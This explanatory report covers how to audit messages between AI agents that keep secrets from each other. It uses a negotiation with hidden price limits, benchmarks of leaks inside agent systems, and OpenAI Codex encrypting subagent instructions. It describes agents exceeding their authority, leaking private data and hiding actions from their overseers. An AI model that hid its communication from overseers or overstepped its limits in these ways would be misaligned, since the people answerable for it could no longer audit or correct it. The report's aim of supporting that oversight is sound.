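# Auditing communication between AI agents that keep information from one another

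## Agents, their messages and the people who answer for them

An AI agent is a computer program, built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and, in a few cases, negotiate prices. Agents working on the same task exchange messages, and those messages can commit money, reveal secrets or pass on a mistake. Auditing them means establishing afterwards what the agents told one another and what they did. An agent often has good reason to withhold information from another agent that serves different people, or that serves the same people in a different job. In those cases, the simplest method of auditing, which is to keep every message and let everyone concerned read all of it, does not work.

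### What an agent is made of

A language model takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or place an order on its own. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, calls the software that lets a model take such actions the harness. The harness runs the model in a loop. The model works out a next step, the harness turns that output into an action such as a database search or a payment, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. Under the framework's definition, a system without such a loop is not an agent. Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI, are well-known harnesses.

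The harness matters to an auditor because the instructions, the model's output, and every tool call and its result pass through it. It is therefore the natural place to record a run, and it usually produces that record. But whoever controls the harness can also decide what the record leaves out.

One model can drive many agents at once. Each running copy has its own context, the text the model is working with, and nothing in it reaches another copy unless software passes it on. This makes it possible to give each agent only the information its role requires, a practice known as compartmentalisation.

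### How one agent hands work to another

An agent delegates when it gives part of its task to another agent. In coding tools, one agent routinely splits up the job, starts several worker agents and collects their results. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, saw little deliberate coordination of this kind outside software. When a customer-service system did pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist, it passed on the entire original context. This leaves little room for misunderstanding, but it also means that no information is compartmentalised.

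Delegating a task to an agent also delegates authority, which should narrow with each handoff. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a working draft submitted to the body that writes the internet's technical standards, traces the chain from a user to an agent, then to sub-agents and outside services. In one sample record, an agent gives a sub-agent permission only to send email, for about half an hour.

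Booking a plane ticket through several agents shows what can go wrong. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that they cannot cancel. Any of the three agents may be at fault. Unless some record links the original request to each hand-over, the user cannot find out which company owes the refund.

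### How agents of different organisations exchange messages

Agents from different companies need a common format, which two open protocols provide. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects it to other agents. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, now hosts both.

An MCP message can be very short. The sample in the July 2026 announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) calls a tool named "search" with a one-word query, "otters", and includes the protocol version and the name of the calling software. The revision it announces also requires the tool's name to appear in a header outside the message body, so that a company's gateway can route or refuse a call without reading the body. The tool's name in the header is metadata, meaning information about a message other than its content, and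 metadata can reveal a lot. If a buyer's agent calls a tool for requesting a bigger budget, anyone who sees the header can infer that the agent is seeking more money. The same revision removed sessions, so each request stands alone, and an auditor who wants to link the calls from a single run needs another way to do it.

A2A has to carry more because the other party is also an agent. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) summarizes the protocol as four objects. An Agent Card is a file that describes an agent, its abilities and how to reach it. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier, a history and a current state, such as "working" or "completed". A Message can contain text, raw data, a link or structured fields. An Artifact is whatever the task produced. Everything else about the other agent is hidden, including its tools, memory, model and plan.

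*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a task that uses both protocols. A restaurant's agent reads the stock list through MCP, then asks several suppliers' agents through A2A for a price and a delivery date. Each supplier's agent may draw on private information to answer, and the restaurant sees only the answer. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version came out in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that it is in live use in supply chains, finance and mobile phones.

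So A2A already hides each company's inner workings from the other, and from an auditor who has only the A2A traffic. The messages show what an agent offered, but not what its principal had permitted it to offer.

### A sale with two secret limits

Suppose a manufacturer's agent is buying a batch of pumps and may spend up to $20,000, while the supplier's agent may sell for no less than $14,000. Any price in between suits both companies better than no deal, so the agents are negotiating over how to split the $6,000 difference. Economists call each figure a reservation price, which *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines as the highest a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. In that paper, neither side can see the other's figure or be sure at the outset that any price would satisfy both. Each agent has to hide its own figure because,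 for example, a supplier that learned of the $20,000 limit would have little reason to settle for less.

The example goes slightly beyond current practice. Agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, within set limits, but according to Reid and colleagues, humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Reid and colleagues regard using agents on both sides as a near-term extension of a working system.

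Some months later an auditor has to settle two things: whether either agent exceeded its authority, and whether either figure leaked.

To check whether an agent stayed within its authority, an auditor compares the sale price with the agent's limit. A sale at $20,500 breaks the buyer's limit, and a sale at $13,500 breaks the supplier's. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built the same pair of limits into simulated sales, with the buyer's budget standing for the spending cap that a real user would set. The comparison is reliable only if the auditor has the right limit. Suppose the pumps sell for $19,000 and the manufacturer regrets it. A manager could insist that the limit had been $18,000 and try to get out of the contract. The limit may also really have changed during the talks. Reid and colleagues describe agents that commit their company beyond their current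 authority, often because the software checked that authority only at the start. The auditor therefore needs the limit that was in force when the agent accepted, taken from a record that nobody has been able to alter since.

A rule against leaking information is harder to enforce than a price limit. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, gives its buyer written instructions never to accept a price above the reservation price and never to reveal that price in the message the counterpart will read. A harness can enforce the first rule by comparing two numbers before it sends an acceptance. It can't enforce the second that way, because the agent might write the figure in words, hint at what the finance department would tolerate, or attach a file with the budget in it.

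A good guess is not a leak either. The same instructions tell the buyer's agent to infer the other side's hidden position from its prices and language, which is ordinary bargaining. They also forbid the buyer to lower its offer between rounds, so a buyer that has offered $17,000 and keeps to its rules has shown that its limit is at least $17,000. If the pumps had sold for exactly $20,000, the price would look suspicious, but it could have resulted from a leak, a shrewd inference or luck. Somebody would have to read the messages to tell which, and probably also what the supplier's agent had in its context when it named the price.

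### The five parties

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The principals in the sale are the manufacturer and the supplier. They are each other's counterparties, and so are their agents. Each principal wants to see everything its own agent does and would also benefit from seeing what the other's agent does.

The operator is whoever runs the agent. A large company may run its own, but specialist firms also sell agents as a service and may control the harness and the record. If the manufacturer's agent overspends because the operator set it up badly, the manufacturer will want a detailed record, but the operator may prefer a less detailed one.

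The provider supplies the model. Unless the operator runs the model on its own machines, the agent's instructions, including its price limit, usually go to the provider's servers in a form the model can process. Reid and colleagues expect companies that deal with each other to use the same few commercial providers, often without knowing it. A single provider could then handle both the $20,000 and the $14,000 limits, although it has no part in the sale. It may also not want to open its systems to someone else's auditor, because it has its own business to protect.

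The auditor is a person or system entitled to examine the record, such as the manufacturer's finance department, an accounting firm that both companies appoint, or a court. Kühlewind and Birkholz design their system so that the auditor need not trust the agent, but the companies may still have reason not to trust the auditor. They will probably negotiate again next year, and an auditor who has read both limits knows something that either company would pay to learn. If the auditor works for the manufacturer, the supplier has a strong reason to keep the $14,000 out of the record.

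These are roles, and one organisation can fill several of them. A firm that runs its own agent and inspects its own record is principal, operator and auditor at once, which may satisfy its management but need not persuade the supplier. In an ordinary set-up, with no special protection, access looks like this:

| Party | The $20,000 limit | The $14,000 limit | Messages between the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
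| Manufacturer | Yes | Must not | Yes |
| Supplier | Must not | Yes | Yes |
| Operator of one agent | Only if it runs the buyer's agent | Only if it runs the supplier's agent | Yes |
| Provider | If it serves the buyer's agent | If it serves the supplier's agent | Yes |
| Auditor | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |

### Hashes, signatures and encryption

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same hash or to compute a text from its hash. Someone who keeps only the hash of a message can therefore check later whether a message they are shown is the original. Kühlewind and Birkholz want logs to be able to hold just the hash of a conversation while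 the text stays elsewhere. But a hash alone doesn't protect a price limit, because price limits are easy to guess. A supplier that got hold of the hash of the buyer's limit could hash every whole-dollar amount up to $100,000 on an ordinary computer and see which one matched. Commitments, which can be built from hashes, prevent this by mixing in a random secret.

A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a private key. Only that key can produce a valid signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A valid signature shows that the key holder signed exactly this text, which makes the message hard to disown later. As Jones and Blount explain, A2A uses signatures on Agent Cards so that a client can detect tampering. A signature does not show that the text is true, since a key holder can sign a false statement about stock levels as easily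 as an accurate one. It also does not show whether somebody left out other messages.

Encryption scrambles a text so that only the holder of the right key can read it. A sender can encrypt to one chosen reader, and Kühlewind and Birkholz want record formats to support this for a specific auditor, so that whoever stores the record cannot read the encrypted parts. The ordinary web encryption that A2A deployments use only protects messages from eavesdroppers in transit, and the counterparty reads them on arrival. Both kinds of encryption hide a message's content but leave its time, its size and often the names of its sender and recipient visible. Even an unreadable log entry shows that two parties dealt with each other.

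If the two companies encrypt everything and keep the keys, their limits stay secret but the auditor can establish almost nothing. Sharing both companies' complete records with everyone would let the auditor establish a great deal, but it would also expose each company's limit before next year's negotiation. Can an auditor find out whether either agent overstepped its limit, and whether either limit leaked, without revealing the $20,000 and $14,000 figures to the other side?

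## When agents have good reason to withhold information from one another

The manufacturer's agent withholds its $20,000 limit from the supplier's agent, as the manufacturer wants. This is compartmentalisation, which is easy to confuse with deception, privacy or hiding information from an overseer.

Suppose the supplier's agent asks what the buyer can afford. The buyer's agent is withholding information if it says that it does not discuss budgets, but it is deceiving the supplier if it says that the budget is $16,000 when the true limit is higher, because it has given the supplier a false belief. An auditor who knows the true limit can tell these answers apart by reading them. Other answers fall in between, such as "We would struggle to go above $17,000." Human buyers say this sort of thing every day, but whether an agent may say it depends on its principal and the law of misrepresentation.

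Privacy concerns people's claims over information about themselves. The $20,000 is a company's figure, so disclosing it violates nobody's privacy. But a hospital could give every agent exactly the information its role requires and still violate patients' privacy, if it had created a marketing role that requires their diagnoses.

An agent's overseer is anyone who answers for it, either its principal or an auditor working for that principal. A manufacturer's buying agent that hides a $20,500 purchase from the manufacturer is keeping a secret from its overseer. The encryption could be the same as in a message hidden from the supplier, with the only difference being who lacks the key.

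Withholding information is legitimate if it passes four tests. First, someone can name the party the information is kept from. Second, there is a reason for keeping it from that party in particular. Third, that party can still do its job, and nobody has misled it. Fourth, someone accountable for the agent can later find out what it withheld. Withholding the $20,000 limit passes easily, since the supplier can price its pumps without knowing the limit and the manufacturer set it. The fourth test is the contentious one and needs a separate argument, which depends on the reasons for withholding.

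### Reasons for keeping information apart

The most familiar reason is bargaining, as in the sale of the pumps. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, ran the same simulated markets with ten models and varied only what each agent knew about the others. In one game, three buyers and three sellers each name a price once, and the highest bids are matched with the lowest asking prices. Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the others ranked, but 64.1% when they knew everyone's exact figures, because sellers asked for more than buyers would bid and profitable trades fell through.

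Disclosure can also improve outcomes, depending on the model. In one-to-one bargaining, Erdogan and colleagues scored each outcome as 4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)², where v is the buyer's limit, c the seller's and p the price. An even split scores 1 and a failed negotiation scores 0. The pumps would score 1 at $17,000 and about 0.56 at $19,000. Agents that knew both exact limits scored much lower than agents that knew only whether a deal was possible when they ran on Grok 4.7 (0.17 against 0.71), but higher when they ran on GPT-6 Sol (0.83 against 0.71). So the manufacturer has its own reason to hide its limit, but it can't say that hiding it is good for everyone without knowing which models are bargaining.

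Besides its price limit, an agent can have reason to hide how costly delay is to it. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts and specified each agent's cost of delay in its prompt. Both agents knew these settings, which accounted for 90% of the variation in the split of gains that was due to the experiment's design. A manufacturer whose production line will stop without the pumps should probably hide that as carefully as its budget.

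Agents also have reason to withhold personal data. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who has a medical appointment. The human resources department may know about it, but a colleague's agent that asks whether the employee is free at ten needs only the answer "no".

Another reason to withhold information is least privilege, the security rule that each program gets only the access its job requires. A scheduling agent needs a patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis or social security number, as El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) point out in *AgentLeak*. Withholding these details makes sense even if nobody distrusts the agent, because any agent can malfunction or be compromised, and it can't pass on information it never had. The rule also applies to actions. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming.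 How will it work?*, would let a therapy agent know a great deal about its user but give it no means of messaging the user's co-workers.

Independent reviewers must keep their verdicts from each other until each has reached its own. If two agents check the same software change for security holes and one reads the other's verdict before starting, their agreement is only weak evidence that the verdict is right. The same is true of human reviewers. In *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), two outsiders checked 130 agent outputs for leaked secrets. They agreed on about 80% of the outputs, and both found a leak in 10 of them. The paper counts only those 10 as confirmed, which makes sense only because neither person was copying the other.

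The last reason is conflict of interest. A consultancy's agent that helps one supplier prepare a bid learns that supplier's costs. It should not then help a rival bid for the same contract, even if it would keep those costs secret, because it could hardly ignore them when advising the rival.

### Three rules, and what a long memory does to them

Armed forces and intelligence services share documents on a need-to-know basis, which means a reader must have clearance for a document and also need it for the current task. An agent's need for information ends with the task, but the information may stay in its memory. A purchasing agent that needed the $20,000 limit in March may still have it stored in May, when its only job is to ask the supplier about a late delivery. Under need-to-know, the harness would have to delete the figure before the delivery task or store it where the agent can't access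 it during that task.

According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, as summarised in *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. A patient's medical data may go to a physician, but sending it to a bank's loan officer breaks the norms under which the patient gave it. To judge whether sharing is appropriate, one must know whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it was shared. Gupta and colleagues apply this by giving each fact two separate labels, one for whether the task calls for it and one for which users may know it, so a task can call for a fact that some users may not know.

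An agent with a long memory therefore has to store each fact together with its source and the terms on which it was shared. Wang and colleagues found that agents tend to lose this context. They wrote 36 scenarios in which one agent summarises for another a conversation containing useful facts and limits on who may know them, such as "for the scheduler only". When summaries were capped at 25 words, all three models tested kept the facts almost intact but omitted between a quarter and two-fifths of the limits entirely.

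How often agents leaked a secret depended heavily on how the limit on sharing it was worded. When a summary passed on a secret with no limit, agents running on GPT-5-mini leaked it in 44 of 48 cases. Adding "use discretion" reduced this only to 35, while adding "do not disclose" followed by the item reduced it to 2. A correct machine-readable list of permitted readers stopped the leaks on both main models, but the researchers had written that list by hand. Getting software to produce such a list reliably is still an open problem. So is getting the software around an agent to enforce it, which is the aim of information flow control.

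David Brewer and Michael Nash published the Brewer-Nash wall in 1989 to deal with conflicts of interest among consultants and financial advisers. It sorts files by company and puts competing companies in the same conflict class. A consultant may begin with any company in a class, but after opening one company's file, they can no longer open its competitors' files. A second rule restricts writing, so that a consultant who has read one company's confidential files cannot copy their contents to a place where people working for a competitor would see them.

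The wall lasts about as long as a human consultant's memory, but for agents it has to apply to any copy that loads the old notes, including a new one. A shared memory breaks the writing rule as soon as agents for two competitors use it. If the operator has trained the model on earlier runs, the model may also carry some of their contents. But a consultancy can start a new copy of an agent with an empty memory, which it can't do with a person, so it could serve both bidders with copies that have never had access to each other's files. The bidders would want proof of that, which requires a reliable record of what each copy read. In this case, withholding and auditing both depend on that record.

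### How much leaks between agents

The most direct measurement of leaks inside a group of agents comes from AgentLeak, a set of 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In a typical task, the agents have access to 29 private facts and need 3 of them. Two specialists in the relevant field decided which facts each task required. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran each task once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegates to a worker. They then searched the final answer, the messages between the agents and the shared memory for private facts the task did not require, using planted markers, pattern matching and a language model that looks for paraphrases.

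| Where a private fact appeared | Share of 4,979 runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory of the two agents | 46.7% |

Splitting the work among agents reduced leaks in the final answers but greatly increased leaks inside the system. In 41.7% of all runs, information leaked internally but not in the final answer. An auditor who read only final answers would have passed all of these runs, which make up about 60% of the runs with any leak.

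These rates need careful reading. All five models date from 2024, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leaked between agents in 28.1% of runs, while Mistral Large did so in 96.2%. The definition of a leak is also strict. It includes a hospital's coordinator giving the hospital's own worker agent a diagnosis it doesn't need. El Yagoubi and colleagues call this a breach of policy and do not claim that an outsider saw anything. The rates also vary considerably with the choice of tasks. In smaller trials without attackers, messages between agents leaked in only 28–35% of cases. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in the main experiment, but their own breakdown shows a rate of 69.3% in that experiment's attack-free tasks, so something else must explain it. The finding about auditors is better supported. In a separate test of defences, a filter on final answers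 cut leaks in those answers from 48% to 1% but left the internal rate at 31%, because it did not check the internal messages.

Newer models do better but still leak. Gupta and colleagues tested eight of them, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on 265 workplace tasks that agents can complete without improper disclosure, and gave every agent strong instructions to protect privacy. Even with the best combination, GPT-6 Astra with one agent per user, agents leaked something or missed a fact the task required in 79.6% of runs.

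In these tests, giving each user a separate agent reduced inappropriate disclosures. When one agent held all the users' data, an average of 36.8% of the inappropriate details appeared in at least one of three attempts, compared with 19.0% when each user had a separate agent. But the separate agents had to ask each other for the information they needed, and often they didn't. Claude Fable 5.1 gathered 98.7% of the necessary facts when it held all the data and 67.5% when each user had a separate agent.

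Leaks also depended on the kind of detail. Working as a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 0.2% of personal details unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact, such as the medical reason for an absence. When Gupta and colleagues gave separate agents running on that model a mixture of private and shared memory, the agents sent fewer messages and gathered more facts. However, the leaks shifted to the memory, and the share of restricted details that reached the wrong user rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions.

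Gupta and colleagues trace these results largely to the models' poor judgement about what to share and with whom. But models also leak information they recognise as sensitive. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models correctly identified sensitive content 98% of the time and still leaked it in about a third of interactions. Part of the problem is that models that share more useful information also leak more. Sharma and colleagues ran 4,410 pairings of two agents with long memories, using small open-weight models. Qwen3 4B shared 46% of the details that the tasks required and 4.7% of those it should have withheld, compared with 25% and 0.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Leakage was up to three times as high after six turns as after one, and negotiations can easily run longer than six turns.

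*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) adds a structural objection to relying on a model's discretion. The model decides what to disclose by reading the conversation, half of which the other side writes. If a request for private information looks like ordinary teamwork, the model may not recognize it.

### Separate contexts and placeholders

The simplest practical remedy is to run a separate copy of the agent for each counterparty, with its own context and memory. If the manufacturer is talking to three pump suppliers, the harness starts three copies, and each sees only its own supplier's quote. A coordinating agent sees all three quotes and sends the copies short instructions such as "offer $16,500". The coordinator's messages then need to be monitored, because if it forwards its whole context with each instruction, every copy will have all three quotes.

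A placeholder token stands in for a private value. Before a text reaches the model, the harness replaces the manufacturer's bank account number with something like ACCOUNT_1 and records the pair in a lookup table. The model writes "pay from ACCOUNT_1", and the harness restores the real number when it sends the order to the bank. Each counterparty should get a different token for the same value, or two suppliers could compare tokens and discover that they are dealing with the same account. A token's name can also reveal private information, as ONCOLOGIST_1 would.

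Placeholders work for values that an agent only has to pass along. A price limit is harder to replace with a placeholder because the agent reasons about it. The harness could withhold the $20,000 limit and tell the agent only whether a particular offer is acceptable. It would have to restrict how many offers the agent can check, since an agent with unlimited checks can find a whole-dollar limit below $100,000 in 17 tries by halving the range each time. An agent that doesn't know its limit will also plan its concessions less well.

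El Yagoubi and colleagues tested masking with a filter that hid unneeded private facts in messages between agents and in memory. Over 120 tasks, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Deleting exact phrases is less reliable, because a model can say the same thing in other words. Wang and colleagues had two outsiders check 130 outputs after such a deletion, and the check confirmed 10 remaining leaks. Neither separate contexts nor placeholders can hide an agent's behaviour. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes an insurance buyer whose $3,000 budget is cryptographically protected. Her agent makes large concessions early and then levels off just below $3,000, so an attentive insurer can infer the budget from the pattern of concessions.

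Placeholders also let the operator give most auditors the messages without the lookup table, which it can keep for disputes. An auditor who has only the messages can see that the agent sent an account number to a certain supplier on a certain day, but needs the table to read the number or any other replaced value. If the operator loses or deletes the table, however, nobody can recover the values from the messages.

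### Whom the reasons leave out

The case for keeping agents' messages open to the people who answer for them has four steps.

1. Agents may rightly withhold some information.
2. Every good reason for withholding applies to particular readers.
3. Those readers seldom include the people who answer for the agent.
4. So anyone who seals a message against those people needs a further reason.

The bargaining, medical and other examples establish the first step. The second can be checked against them one by one.

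| Information | Kept from | Who may still read it | When the reason lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's price limit | Supplier | Manufacturer and its auditor | When the limit no longer bears on future deals |
| Reason for an absence | Colleagues | Employee, human resources | Perhaps never |
| Patient's diagnosis | Scheduling agent | Treating doctor | Perhaps never |
| Reviewer's verdict | The other reviewer | Whoever commissioned both | When both have reported |
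| Bidder's costs | Anyone working for a rival | Bidder and its advisers | When the costs are public or out of date |

Nobody should read passwords in a log, so the sensible rule is to keep them out of messages altogether and use a placeholder instead. An overseer can still read the message and see that the agent used a password.

The basis for the third step is that the overseer usually supplied the secret or would bear the loss if the agent misused it. The manufacturer, for example, chose the $20,000 limit. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, similarly distinguishes principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from third parties, whose interests it should take into account. It also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight. A model could follow both instructions by withholding information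 from a supplier while being open with the manufacturer. However, this is one company's intention for its own models, and it covers only what the model does. A provider that encrypts messages between agents can keep the principal from reading them even if the model does nothing wrong.

Under this conclusion, anyone who wants to keep the agent's own side from reading a message has the burden of proof, which they might be able to meet. Four cases make the conclusion harder to defend.

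Legal privilege can give agents good reason to withhold information. When a client's agent tells a law firm's agent about a weak point in the client's case, the law shields the exchange from the opponent, and El Yagoubi and colleagues note that an unauthorised disclosure can forfeit this protection completely. The client and the supervising lawyer can still audit the messages, because they answer for the two agents and the privilege already covers them. Privilege is a further reason to keep out a regulator or the operator's technical staff, and the firm can instead appoint a reviewer whom the privilege covers. The case is harder when an employee uses the company's agent to consult a private lawyer about a claim against the company. The company runs the agent, but in that exchange the agent acts for the employee, so the company is the opponent, and running the agent is not enough to make it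 the overseer.

Medical data is a more serious challenge to the claim that overseers are seldom among the excluded, which is weak in hospitals because the reason for withholding also applies inside the organisation. A technician who checks a hospital's agents has no good reason to browse diagnoses, and El Yagoubi and colleagues interpret the "minimum necessary" standard in HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, as restricting sharing within an organisation as well as outside it. But how much the standard lets a reviewer see depends on the purpose. To check whether the scheduling agent received diagnoses, the technician only needs to see that a message contained one, which a placeholder can show. If a patient complains that the insurer received the wrong diagnosis, someone has to read the actual words, and HIPAA's rules count auditing among the operations for which a hospital may use its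 records. This supports masking diagnoses in everyday checks, but not using messages that nobody at the hospital can ever open.

An auditor may also work for the other side. Suppose the supplier suspects that its $14,000 limit leaked to the manufacturer's agent and sends its own auditor to read everything in that agent's context. The manufacturer can rightly refuse, because the auditor works for the party from which it is hiding the $20,000. The argument still holds, since it concerned only an agent's own overseers. But it doesn't help the supplier enough, because the manufacturer would have profited from a leak and its own auditor therefore has little incentive to look hard for one. The supplier needs either a reader whom both companies trust or a check that reveals only whether the limit leaked.

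A trusted reader is also a security risk. An accounting firm that audited this sale and hundreds like it would hold a list of what every buyer will pay and every supplier will accept, and one bribe or break-in would expose all of it. A model provider that served both sides of many such sales would be in much the same position. Ordinary logs can also contain secrets. El Yagoubi and colleagues examined system logs on 100 tasks per model and found private data in more than 60% of cases for every model.

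Dividing the secrets avoids the danger of pooling them. Each company can have an auditor who sees only that company's record. An accounting firm can put a Brewer-Nash wall between its own staff. A neutral auditor can keep records sealed and open only those for the disputed sale, with several parties sharing control of the key, as in escrow. These measures slow auditing and mean that auditors look mainly where someone has complained, but victims tend not to notice harms such as a leaked price limit. If the pumps had sold for $19,900, the manufacturer might have thought that the supplier's agent had negotiated well.

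## The encrypted messages between agents in OpenAI's Codex

In June 2026 OpenAI changed Codex, its coding tool, to encrypt the instructions a main agent gives its subagents. The subagents can still read their instructions in full, but the developer who runs the agents and has to answer for what they do cannot. The history on the developer's machine now stores these instructions as ciphertext, and only OpenAI has the key.

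ignatremizov, in *Regression*, a complaint filed on GitHub, where OpenAI publishes Codex's code, dates the change to 5 June. It affects releases after 0.137.0 in which the developer uses the second version of Codex's multi-agent system. Programmers call an update a regression when it breaks something that used to work, which in this case was a readable audit trail.

### The path of one message

Codex is a harness that runs on the developer's machine, while the models run on OpenAI's servers. An instruction from one agent to another therefore passes through the developer's machine on the way. *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026), a blog post about the change, traces the path:

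1. The main agent's model decides to delegate and writes a task, such as checking the login code for errors.
2. OpenAI's servers encrypt the task and send Codex a request to start a subagent, with ciphertext in place of the task.
3. Codex saves the request in its local history without decrypting it.
4. Codex starts the subagent by sending the same ciphertext back to OpenAI's servers.
5. The servers decrypt the task, and the subagent's model reads it as plain text.

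The ciphertext passes through the developer's machine because the local program has to keep whatever the model will need again. According to OpenAI's description of Codex, each new turn includes the conversation so far. OpenAI can read the messages that the developer's machine carries, whereas the company behind an encrypted messaging app can't read the messages it carries because its users hold the keys.

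OpenAI sells the same kind of delegation to companies that build their own agents, through its programming interface (API). In that version, OpenAI's servers start the subagents themselves and send the customer's software a record of each step. OpenAI's guide to the feature, in the version of 22 November 2026, still describes the messages between agents as encrypted. This table combines the guide with what developers reported about Codex:

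| Part of the exchange | Can the developer read it? |
|---|---|
| Names of the sending and receiving agents | Yes |
| Type of action, such as starting a subagent or assigning more work | Yes |
| How much of the main agent's conversation the subagent receives | Yes, in the API |
| Text of the task | No |
| Subagent's tool calls and their results | Yes |
| Text the subagent writes as output | Yes |
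| Subagent's messages to the main agent | Not in the API |
| Models' reasoning | No, and OpenAI hid it before June too |

The guide also says that summaries of the models' reasoning, which might have contained clues to the missing task, are unavailable when the multi-agent feature is on.

### What an auditor loses

Suppose the manufacturer builds its buying agent on this API. The main agent knows the $20,000 limit and assigns a subagent to negotiate with the supplier, and the subagent accepts a price of $20,500. The record shows the acceptance, because the subagent made it through a tool call. It also shows that the main agent sent a message, but not whether the message gave the limit as $20,000 or $22,000. The manufacturer therefore can't tell whether the main agent passed on the wrong limit or the subagent ignored the right one, and these faults need different fixes.

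The readable details help a little. If the record shows that the subagent received the main agent's whole conversation, the auditor knows that the subagent had the correct limit in its context. But in the encrypted message, the main agent might still have told the subagent to exceed that limit.

The manufacturer's harness can still block any acceptance above $20,000. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes similar controls, which administrators set and users cannot override. One sample rule lets Codex view proposed code changes on GitHub but not alter them. Such rules apply to actions, so they don't depend on anyone reading the agents' messages. They are less useful for explaining an action they allowed. For example, a commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, imagined an investigator finding an encrypted message followed by a command that deletes a user database.

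Similarly, an auditor checking for leaks can read what the subagent wrote to the supplier and see whether it revealed the $20,000, but can't see whether the main agent told the subagent more than it needed to know. These hidden messages matter because El Yagoubi and colleagues found far more leaks in messages between agents than in final answers.

### Which models the change affected

The second multi-agent system was optional at first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* (2026), developers using GPT-5.5 for a while could not turn off encryption, even with the setting meant to do so. OpenAI then apparently switched that model back to readable messages. By the time the article was published, encryption was mandatory for Sol and Terra, the larger GPT-5.6 models, while Luna, the smallest, still used readable messages.

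OpenAI's guide covers every GPT-5.6 model and newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Luna's messages are therefore encrypted in the API, although Codex itself may still treat Luna differently. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) collects the notes for Codex versions 0.166 to 0.170, which run to 18 November, and none of them mentions a return to readable tasks.

### Hidden from other agents, the operator or an auditor

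A sealed message can exclude other agents, the operator or an outside auditor, and each exclusion needs its own justification.

Keeping messages from other agents is ordinary compartmentalisation, but Codex hardly needed encryption for it. Its subagents already had separate contexts, and the agent that receives a message reads all of it. Because Codex agents can run commands on the developer's machine, the encryption may have stopped subagents with access to the history files from reading each other's tasks. Restricting the subagents' access to those files would have prevented this without hiding the messages from the developer.

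The encryption excludes the operator. None of the good reasons for withholding information between agents applies to the operator, so OpenAI needs another reason. One possible defence is that the encryption doesn't hide a new kind of information from the developer using Codex. OpenAI already hid the models' reasoning, and a commenter on Hacker News suggested that the company now regards subagents' work as an extension of that reasoning. On this view, a model that splits a problem among copies of itself shouldn't have to reveal more than one that works through it alone.

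The defence does not account for what the developer could see before the task was also hidden. When only a single agent's reasoning is hidden, the developer can still read the request it received and the actions it took, and judge whether the request justified the actions. When the task is hidden too, the developer can read what the subagent did but not what it was asked to do. *Codex Is Still Open Source* makes a similar distinction between content that helps a model think and content that directs another agent to act.

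An outside auditor usually gets the record from the operator, so if the operator can't read the messages, the auditor usually can't either. OpenAI could decrypt messages for a court or an accounting firm while refusing the operator, but its guide describes no such service. Even if OpenAI offered one, the auditor would be relying on a company with an interest in the outcome, because if the sealed message told the subagent that it could spend $22,000, OpenAI's own model made the error.

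The auditor would also need OpenAI to have kept a working key, possibly for years. The Decoder reports that decryption sometimes failed even while the agents were running, including when both agents used the same model. Placing keys in escrow with a third party would reduce this dependence on OpenAI.

The law partly determines how urgent the auditor's problem is. In *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, Vaughan (2026) warned in July that encrypted instructions could put companies in conflict with the record-keeping rules in the EU's AI Act, which he expected to apply from August. Those rules cover only high-risk systems, and most coding work is unlikely to count. The EU has also postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). A company may still need the record much sooner, for a contract dispute or an internal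 investigation.

### Why OpenAI might have done it

The Decoder reported that OpenAI had confirmed the change but not explained it. The motives people have suggested are therefore conjecture, though some fit the facts better than others.

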